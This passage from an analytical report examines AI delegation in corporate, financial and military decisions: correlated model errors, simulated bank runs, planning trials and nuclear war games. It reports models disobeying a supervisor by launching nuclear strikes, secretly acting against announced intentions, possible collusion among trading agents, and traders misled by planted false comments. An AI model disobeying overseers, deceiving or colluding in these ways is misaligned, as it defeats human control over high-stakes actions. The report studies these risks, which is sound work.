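The institution adjusts α using Bayesian inference, which revises the probability of each possible state of the world as evidence arrives. It also calculates what Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk, which is how uncertain the current beliefs are multiplied by how serious the consequences could be, with an increase if the beliefs have been unstable. A higher Belief-at-Risk lowers α or leaves it unchanged. The AI can't gain authority merely by reporting more confidence, which is a sensible safeguard because some models are poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

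In Dixon's simulations, this policy scored higher than five simpler ones when the AI was fragile, improving or consistently good, but a simpler rule that pulled decisions back towards the established process did better when the AI was persistently poor. He also ran the policy on past market data. The results are encouraging but not surprising, because the score penalised the risks that his policy was designed to avoid.

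The formula suits an investment fund, which can put a quarter of the AI's preferred amount into a share and soon see the result. A board can average two prices, but it can't close a quarter of a factory or accept half of a merger. It also gets very little evidence for adjusting α. Suppose the directors think their machine's q is equally likely to be a safe 0.05% or an unsafe 1%. After ten years and 100 clean decisions, the probability that they have the safe machine rises only from 50% to 72%. Reaching 95% would take about 31 years.

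### When a good record stops applying

All these calculations assume that q stays the same. Suppose a machine's q is 0.01% in normal years and 5% in a financial crisis, and that each year has a one-in-twenty chance of a crisis. Its long-run average is about 0.26%, well above the company's limit. Yet there is a 60% chance that the first ten years pass without a crisis, and the machine would then almost certainly have a clean record. Even 3,000 clean decisions, if all were made in normal years, would show only that the machine is safe in normal years.

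An AI system's success can also change the conditions it works in. Once business owners learn that a buyer using the software pays more for companies whose sales are growing, they have a reason to bring orders forward before selling their company. The software's valuations then get worse even though nobody has altered it.

More often, the company or its vendor will alter the AI system. Pan and colleagues say that evidence about a system covers only the exact configuration tested, so if the model, its instructions, its tools or its data sources change, the institution has to retest whatever the change affects. They apply the same rule to systems that modify themselves, treating each lasting change as a repair that needs fresh testing.

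Frequent new releases make it almost impossible to accumulate a long record for any one version. Cotra notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A company that makes ten major decisions a year would make about two in that time. A new version is usually better on average, but in the battery simulation some of the leading models of late 2025 did worse than earlier ones.

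A new chief executive, like a new model, arrives without a record in the job. But directors have long experience of how people fail, and a new executive is unlikely to fail in a way that no executive has before. Directors have much less experience of how new models fail.

The company could keep the old version, if the vendor still offered it, and give up the improvements. Or it could run its past cases through both versions and examine every difference. If the two disagree on six cases out of 200, staff can study those six closely instead of starting again. That would probably catch a broad change in judgement, such as a new reluctance to invest. But a new fault that caused a ruinous mistake once in 1,000 decisions would have only an 18% chance of appearing in the 200 cases.

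## Financial institutions and errors made in common

A bank could run all these tests, find its AI reliable enough and still make the financial system more dangerous by using it. If nine other banks have tested and bought the same AI, all ten may make the same mistake on the same day. This matters especially in finance because banks already leave many decisions to software and one bank's losses easily spread to others.

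### What finance has handed over

Software has executed trades for decades, and it increasingly decides who gets a loan. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities. A draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that several banks use AI models to approve or decline applications for credit cards and car loans. At one regional bank, models gave at least three months' warning of over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad in 2022. The bank approached the borrowers at risk, and over 80% of them avoided default. These figures are hard to judge without the number of false alarms, since some of those borrowers would have repaid anyway.

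Asset managers use machine learning to forecast volatility and adjust portfolios, and some private equity firms use it to find companies for their staff to consider. But the Financial Stability Board found little evidence of generative AI trading entirely by itself, and it describes banks as more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions.

People still decide how much capital each division of a bank receives, although Kazakhstan's state investment fund has given an AI system a vote on its board. People also manage crises. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, American officials decided over a weekend to protect all its depositors.

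Central banks also leave interest rate decisions to people, though AI can simulate those decisions. Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, simulated the committee that sets US interest rates, using an LLM agent for each member. Over 218 meetings since 2000, the simulation missed the actual rate by an average of 0.083 percentage points and correctly predicted a rise, cut or hold 91% of the time. It was about as accurate for meetings after the model's training ended, so memorized outcomes probably don't fully explain its accuracy.

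The simulation also came within a quarter of a point in 94% of meetings, but this is less impressive because a forecaster who always predicted no change would usually do the same. More importantly, the score measures agreement with the committee, so repeating the committee's mistakes raises it. A central bank could use such a simulation to rehearse a meeting. In Kazinnik and Sinclair's earlier version, political pressure increased dissent but lowered the average rate only from 4.42% to 4.38%. Such results don't show which rate would be best for the economy.

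### Ten banks and one mistake

A correlated error is a mistake that several decision-makers make together because they share a source. Suppose ten banks must each decide whether to keep lending to property developers, and each gets such decisions wrong 5% of the time. On average, 5% of the banks err, but the actual share varies from one decision to the next. Variance measures how widely it varies. For a single bank it is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. For ten banks with independent errors it is 0.0475/10, because one bank's mistake usually coincides with the others' correct decisions. If every pair of banks has a correlation of ρ between their errors, it is

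variance = 0.0475 × [(1 − ρ)/10 + ρ]

With a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 0.0304, which is 6.4 times as large as with independent errors. Adding more banks shrinks only the first term in the brackets, so the variance would be at least 0.0285 even with a thousand banks.

One way to get a correlation of 0.6 is for all ten banks to follow the same system in 60% of decisions and decide separately in the rest. The table shows how this affects the chance of a crisis.

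| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks that err | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one bank errs | 40% | 19% |
| Chance that at least five err | about 1 in 16,000 | 3% |
| Chance that all ten err | about 1 in 10 trillion | 3% |

The banks with correlated errors would look safer most of the time, because decisions on which any of them errs are only about half as common. But when one bank errs, the others often do too.

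Requiring a machine to do at least as well as a bank's executives may be a suitable standard for one bank but not for ten. Suppose executives err 5% of the time and a vendor offers a machine that errs 2% of the time. An isolated error costs a bank $1 billion, which the system can absorb, but ten simultaneous errors cause a crisis that costs the economy $500 billion. Each bank that buys the machine cuts its own expected loss from $50 million per decision to $20 million. But if all ten buy it and follow it every time, they make the same errors at once, and the economy's expected loss rises from about $500 million to $10 billion, even though every bank has met the standard.

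The example assumes that the executives err independently, which makes them look better than they are. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks bought similar mortgage securities and trusted the same credit ratings. A supervisor should therefore compare the correlation among the machines' errors with the correlation among the errors of the bankers they replace, which nobody has measured well.

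### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Two banks that buy the same model share its faults, and an update can change both banks' decisions overnight. Banks that buy from different vendors may still use models trained on much of the same text and give those models the same news and credit data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models and finds that they often choose the same wrong answer. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

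Asking several models and taking a vote may therefore help less than it seems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote often went against it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) points out that some agreement on wrong answers may come from faulty questions. People also fall for tempting wrong answers.

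Forecasts and trades show similar patterns. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. The formula used for the ten banks gives a corresponding correlation of about 0.68.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied a share's price, its recent movements and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the share's price and its true value, then measured how closely the rest agreed. Averaging the models' trades could remove only about half of the remaining variance, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. Pairs of more capable models agreed more, but pairs from the same developer did not agree significantly more than other pairs. If that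 holds generally, banks can't avoid common errors just by using different vendors. But seven models form only 21 overlapping pairs, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more agreement between models with shared characteristics.

### Machines as traders and depositors

Correlated decisions do no harm when the AI systems making them are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in a single share whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. They told the AI traders the true value, and the price followed it more closely as AI traders replaced traders that bought and sold at random.

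The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. This was close to a worst case, because the comments included trading instructions and all the AI traders in each market used the same model. Still, a convincing false report could reach every bank's AI within seconds.

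In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested whether AI agents would cause a bank run. In each of twelve rounds, fifteen AI depositors decided whether to withdraw their money from a bank that could survive if enough of them stayed. Each withdrawal could force the bank to sell assets at a discount, leaving less for the other depositors. The researchers ran the game five times with each of seven models, and the bank failed in 27 of the 35 games. In a similar game about renewing loans, the borrower failed in 29 of 35 games, and the agents in both games had no instructions to cause trouble.

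The design may exaggerate the danger. In each round, depositors gave a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation decided at random whether they did. A depositor who said 10% in all 12 rounds would have a 72% chance of withdrawing at some point (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72). The experiment also compared models with one another rather than with people, who start bank runs too. Fu and colleagues note that customers tried to withdraw more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day.

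The most useful result is that the failure rate fell from 77% to 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before leaving. The coalition worked best when many depositors joined early. Real banks would have to write such terms into contracts before a panic, because software can withdraw money in seconds, which leaves no time to negotiate.

Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, used a language model to simulate human depositors who read one another's posts. More connections between depositors made runs more likely and faster, even when the bank's finances were the same. A popular AI adviser could connect depositors even more tightly, because thousands might ask it whether their money was safe and receive the same answer.

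### The case that machines herd less

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found evidence that AI could make markets calmer. They used AI models to repeat a classic experiment in which each investor has a private clue about an asset and can see how the market is moving. According to the summary in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models followed their own clue 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for the financial professionals in the original experiment. Information cascades, in which investors ignore their own clues and copy the crowd, appeared in up to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

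Other experiments partly support this. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), models kept prices near an asset's true value in a type of market where people tend to create bubbles. But *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that AI traders have biases much like people's, and *Machine Spirits* (2026) finds that it is hard to predict whether a market of AI traders will produce a bubble.

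Both sides could be right, because investors can make the same mistake without copying each other. Hansen and Lee gave their investors different clues, so an investor that trusted its own clue added new information to the market. Ten banks that give similar models the same news are working from much the same information, and their models could all sell the same bonds on the same morning even if each ignored the others. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models are less prone to panic by imitation, but weak evidence that their errors are independent.

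Neither side has evidence from real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, found no study that measured herding among them in live trading.

### Speed without a stop

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. It had installed new software on its trading servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server started a disused program that kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled, turning 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, found that 97 automated emails had mentioned an error before trading opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made the problem worse.

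The program was far simpler than modern AI. The company lost about $10 million a minute because it had no automatic limit on its total position and no clear procedure for stopping. A limit would have halted the trading without anyone having to understand the fault.

In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to check orders against financial limits before they reach an exchange. In 2013 it fined Knight $12 million, the first penalty under that rule. Exchanges introduced kill switches that cut off a firm's trading, and in 2014 the SEC required exchanges and other important market operators to test their systems more thoroughly. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their orders at once.

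These controls work well when one firm's software fails and other firms keep trading, but less well when many firms make the same error, because if every bank stops buying at once, sellers have nobody to sell to. The Bank of England is exploring trading kill switches for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Such a switch would need to stop a machine that has gone wrong without stopping one that is helping to keep the market open.

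### What central banks fear

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argued in 2024 that AI could shorten a financial crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. When trouble starts, a bank can hold its assets or sell them. If its AI system predicts that other banks will sell, the bank does best to sell first, and the other banks' systems will make the same calculation. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned the same year that reliance on the same algorithms could worsen herding, runs and forced sales.

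The Bank of England has since extended its concern to agents. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that AI is creating deeper connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. It adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the bank's Financial Policy Committee, also warned that trading agents might collude and reduce the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

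These warnings rest mostly on theory, simulations and past crises that people caused. They are still reasonable, because if a supervisor waits for real-world evidence of a common error, that evidence might be a crisis.

### How the rules treat an adviser

In model-risk guidance from 2011, American supervisors expected banks to test the models they relied on and have qualified people, independent of the developers, challenge them. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that three agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026.

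In their new guidance on model risk, banking regulators exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving" (American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*). The guidance still covers other AI models and applies to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (Patomak, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*).

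If a large bank's chief risk officer uses a statistical model to estimate losses at 10% unemployment, the guidance covers that model. If she then asks a language model whether to stop lending to property developers, the guidance doesn't cover its advice, even though the advice may matter more. Supervisors still expect the bank to use its general risk management to decide what checks such tools need, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The agencies plan to ask for comments on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

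British rules that took effect in May 2024 are broader in that they count a method as a model even if its output is qualitative, which makes it easier to apply the rules to written advice to executives. They cover banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, and require these banks to make a senior manager responsible for model risk.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its final, non-binding guidance on 15 October 2026. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB advises firms to define, according to risk, when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. That was sensible, since a manager who thinks of ten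 agents as ten employees may wrongly expect ten independent opinions.

Most of these rules concern whether a model suits the bank that uses it, so ten banks could all comply while using the same model. Supervisors would also need to know which banks use similar systems, but the Financial Stability Board said in 2025 that limited data made market correlations and dependence on outside providers particularly hard to monitor.

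A supervisor could get some of that information by giving every large bank's system the same imaginary crisis and comparing the recommendations. Central banks already test banks' finances against common scenarios. If eight systems out of ten recommended selling the same government bonds, the supervisor would have identified a danger without needing to know whether selling was right for any one bank. The supervisor would have to repeat the exercise whenever the banks changed their models, and systems that didn't recommend selling in the test might still recommend it in a real crisis.

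## Military command and decisions to use force

An AI that makes good decisions for a company could still be unfit to make them in a war. Nobody can undo a mistaken air strike the way a central bank can rescue a failing bank. Commanders also face an enemy who tries to deceive them and their software, and they often have very little time to decide.

Military decisions fall into three levels: selecting targets (which vehicle, building or person to strike), planning operations (which forces to send, where and in what order), and deciding whether to go to war and for what purpose. An army may select thousands of targets in a month, which gives it a record of how its choices turned out, though an incomplete one because it often can't find out who was inside a building it destroyed. A government may face a decision about a major war only once in a generation, which makes going to war the clearest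 example of a high-level decision.

### What armed forces use AI for

The US military's Maven programme began in 2017 with software that picked out objects in drone video. It now combines many kinds of intelligence on one screen and suggests targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 soldiers using Maven could match a targeting cell that had employed roughly 2,000 people during the Iraq war. Israel's army has used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings to strike in Gaza. According to the Israeli magazine +972, the army also used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants.

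Some weapons already fire without a person approving each shot. Many warships carry Phalanx guns, which can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles automatically because a crew would have only seconds to react. An officer decides when to switch on that mode, so the gun resembles trading software that carries out a sale a person has chosen.

AI also helps with planning. The US commands for the Pacific and Europe have tried planning software under a project called Thunderforge. *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* claims large time savings, but it is an advertisement by the supplier, Scale AI. During the 2026 war with Iran, technical specialists worked beside the staff of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, and prototyped dozens of apps (Vincent 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). The head of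 the Air Force's special operations said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the same war (Seck 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*).

No government has said that it lets AI decide whether to go to war, but AI can influence that decision by summarising the intelligence and drafting the options that leaders see.

### Why a commander might hand over decisions

The argument for delegation rests mainly on speed. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a president might have less than ten minutes of that to decide how to respond. Drones and missiles can reach a ship or a base much faster. An army that waits for human approval of every shot may lose to one that doesn't. *‘Let the AI do it’* (Stassis, 2026) gives the conclusion that Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the US Air Force, drew from comparing machines with human operators.

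Commanders also receive far more drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images than their staffs can study. Their experience may help them less than it seems. Søren Sjøgren concluded from 30 interviews with current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers that they rely on professional judgement, discretion and intuition. Intuition is most reliable when people have practised a task many times and seen the results, but no serving commander has fought a war between major nuclear powers.

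The need for speed is a good reason to automate a ship's last line of defence, but usually a poor reason to automate the decision to go to war, because leaders can often give themselves more time to decide. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers met for 43 hours, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Many of them favoured an air strike at first, and a faster process might well have led to one, but Kennedy eventually chose a naval blockade.

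### The Air Force's planning trials

The best-known comparisons of AI with human military planners come from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH. In the second experiment of 2025, software and people proposed ways to attack targets. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the software produced plans about 400 times faster than the human staff, but that some would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude said that a person would have to check the software's plans for the foreseeable future. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the enthusiasm of the official press release.

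The U.S. Air Force release *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. One tool's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time, and at that rate about 90 of the 300 would be invalid. If an officer had to check all 300, at one minute each, the review would take five hours, and the software's speed would save little time.

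In the third experiment, in September 2025, teams from the American, Canadian and British forces and the developers of several AI tools worked on problems such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting warship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software took less than a minute to produce a plan, and people took about 19 minutes. The Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans.

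The officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, described several reasons for caution to the reporters of Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

- The Air Force deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data beforehand.
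- The participants couldn't use their normal classified networks.
- None of the tools was ready for real operations, and drafting options is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out.

The published comparison also compares the best tool with people in general, which favours the software. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself and didn't name the companies. A plan counted as valid if it could work, which is a lower standard than beating an enemy who reacts to it.

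Still, the gap is too large to dismiss. People forgot or misremembered what they had read, as one would expect given the limits of human memory, and real staffs also face unfamiliar problems under stress. The result is good evidence for letting software draft options, but the case for delegation would require comparing the software alone with a staff that uses it. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's plans "80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that officers could still improve them. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the series continued in 2026.

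### A flawed plan at the Army War College

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a war game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 in which a team of officers used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the officers took half an hour to notice. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. The officers showed automation bias, although their instructors already had doubts about using AI so early.

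In an exercise earlier that month, students drafted a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the model's first one. Only the instructor pointed out that neither the students nor the model had considered Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent. The exercise is weak evidence for that, since the scenario never mentioned Taiwan and the students missed it too.

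Other trials at the college found that language models were unreliable at arithmetic, geography and remembering long exchanges. Models newer than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, are much better at calculation. The researchers describe their war-game evidence as anecdotal. They worry more about officers deferring to the models than about the models' arithmetic, and officers may defer more to a better model.

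### Language models in simulated wars

Planning trials can't show how an AI would advise a government on whether to fight, so researchers have tested language models in simulated conflicts. Two studies from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, each time putting copies of one model in charge of eight invented nations. All five tended to escalate, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many broad points but could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with details of the scenario. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's orders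 by launching nuclear strikes.

In Payne's much more detailed experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement, and both sides moved at once. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and disclosed this only to that model.

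In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and designed for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation, as a share of the 14 times it played a side.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached at least the threat of a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
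| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, though it had already chosen very extreme actions. Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately. No model ever chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved giving ground. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25% of the time.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only once in six attempts, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. An army that tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other details may explain part of the change.

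The 95% figure is weak evidence of how often a real adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. The games rewarded winning, the models were told in some scenarios that their opportunity might not come again, and no real lives were at stake. No people played the same games for comparison. Payne also points out that the world has only 80 years' experience of nuclear weapons, so human restraint may be weaker than the record suggests.

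*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used simpler questions and got milder answers. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might turn nuclear. Eight models chose from fixed options and answered every version of each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but each chose to use them in less than 2%.

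This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a crisis involves many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If each side had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, at least one would be used in nearly half of such games (1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48). The pressure to win may account for much of the remaining difference.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers matched on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also chose nuclear use most often. The models picked nuclear options 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in policy. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and some of its designers work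 for Scale AI, which sells such software to the military.

Even the language of a prompt can change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English trials and none of the Japanese ones. GPT-5.2 recommended it at least 93% of the time in every language. The test was deliberately extreme. A launch guaranteed victory, the instructions left out all moral considerations, and Touchent presented the scenario as a board game so that the models wouldn't refuse. Even so, no government would want advice on a nuclear strike to depend on which language its staff used.

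*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that in a simulated dispute among allies over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the instructions emphasised coercion. These experiments are good evidence that a machine's advice on war can change for reasons its users wouldn't notice, but poor evidence that machines are more warlike than people, since only Lamparth and colleagues compared the two directly. People are inconsistent too, but a president usually hears several advisers who disagree, whereas copies of one model may share the same bias.

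### Approving a strike in twenty seconds

Governments often answer such worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each strike. This approval is a weak safeguard if the person has no time to judge. In April 2024, +972 reported that Israeli officers had often spent about 20 seconds on a person marked by Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Its sources said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people and was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would mean up to 3,700 mistakes. Checking the target's sex would catch very few of them. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine every target independently.

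The US Army's goals raise the same problem. Probasco reported that the 18th Airborne Corps, the unit she studied, wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people shared them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. The puzzle-solvers who had 30 seconds per question caught very few of the chatbot's mistakes.

Defenders of automation reply that human approval never guaranteed good judgement. In July 1988 the captain of the American warship USS Vincennes approved the missile launch that destroyed an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members misread the data and told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards them.

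Human judgement has also prevented disasters. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. That expectation gave him an independent reason to doubt the system, which an officer who sees only a name, a photograph and a confidence score does not have.

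These cases show that armies should measure how well human reviewers catch errors, rather than whether a reviewer is present. An army could do this by adding some false targets to those its reviewers check in training and counting how many they reject. If reviewers approve nearly all the false targets, the army should give them more time and independent information, or admit that the software is choosing the targets.

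### Plans that a commander can't understand

If a machine became much better at strategy than any general, its best plans might look like mistakes. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, expert commentators at first thought one of its strongest moves was an error. Wilcox and Metcalf mention speculation that commanders may end up carrying out valid strategies they cannot understand. To get much of the benefit of such a machine, a commander would have to accept some plans that seem strange, but accepting all of them would mean handing over the decision.

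A game of Go has fixed rules and ends within hours, so anyone can soon see whether a strange move worked, but a commander has to act on a strange plan before finding out whether it will work. Suppose a staff can't understand ten of an AI's plans, of which four are brilliant and six are mistaken. Following all ten makes sense only if the four successes gain more than the six failures lose, and a single failure might destroy an army.

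A plan that nobody understands is also hard to carry out. American officers are supposed to tell subordinates the purpose of an operation and let them choose how to achieve it, so that they can adapt when the enemy does something unexpected or radio contact fails. Subordinates can't adapt a plan if nobody can explain its purpose.

People may be able to understand the reasoning behind a plan they couldn't have invented. In 1950, many senior officers thought General Douglas MacArthur's proposed landing at Inchon, in Korea, was reckless because of the tides and narrow channels. He argued that the enemy would think so too and leave the port weakly defended, and the landing succeeded. A commander could ask an AI for the same kind of argument and send scouts to check its main assumptions. If the AI can't give one, the commander should treat the plan as a gamble and refuse it if failure would be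 disastrous.

### The rules in late 2026

Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department rewrote in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the word "appropriate" leaves the military a great deal of discretion. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before developers build them and again before troops use them, with exceptions for some defensive systems.

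Some AI companies want stricter limits than the military does. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

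The courts disagree. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation made under a different law, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Anthropic asked for a further hearing in the Washington case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it.

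An army needs to know a vendor's limits on the use of its model before a battle, but removing those limits wouldn't make the model more reliable. The military could test a model beforehand, keep that version unchanged during operations and choose another supplier for tasks the vendor rejects.

Governments agree more widely on human control of nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use these weapons. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed this together in November 2024. A month later, the United States declared in law that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires deliberate human action.

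These commitments concern the final decision and its execution. A president could honour them and still rely on software to detect the attack, judge whether it was real and recommend a response. With less than ten minutes to decide, a president would have little chance of checking the software's output. A government that wants people to keep real authority over nuclear weapons would also have to preserve warning systems and advisers that don't depend on the same software.

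## Who answers for the decision in law and in public

The fifth premise is that someone can still answer for the result when a machine decides. Answering for a result can mean three things. Liability is the duty to pay for harm. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and the risk of being removed for it. Legitimacy is the right to make the decision.

### One failed purchase

Suppose the manufacturer's board lets an AI buy companies, and the AI buys the competitor for $12 billion. Two years later, a cheaper kind of battery has taken over the market, the competitor is worth $3 billion, and the manufacturer closes two factories.

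The shareholders bear the $9 billion loss. If the vendor's contract caps damages at one year's fees of $5 million, they can recover almost nothing from the vendor. Company law also makes it hard to sue the directors.

The chair can tell the shareholders why the board trusted the AI, but not why this competitor seemed better than the others, because she didn't make that choice. The shareholders can vote her out, but if her successor keeps the AI, the system that made the decision will still be in place.

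A dismissed factory worker could question the legitimacy of the decision even if the purchase had doubled the company's profits. Unlike the directors, whom shareholders elected, the AI had not been elected by anyone.

Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others. An insurer might repay the whole $9 billion, for example, without anyone explaining what went wrong. When a board makes a decision itself, the same people have the right to decide, must explain the decision and risk being removed for it, though shareholders still bear most of the loss.

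### Directors in Delaware

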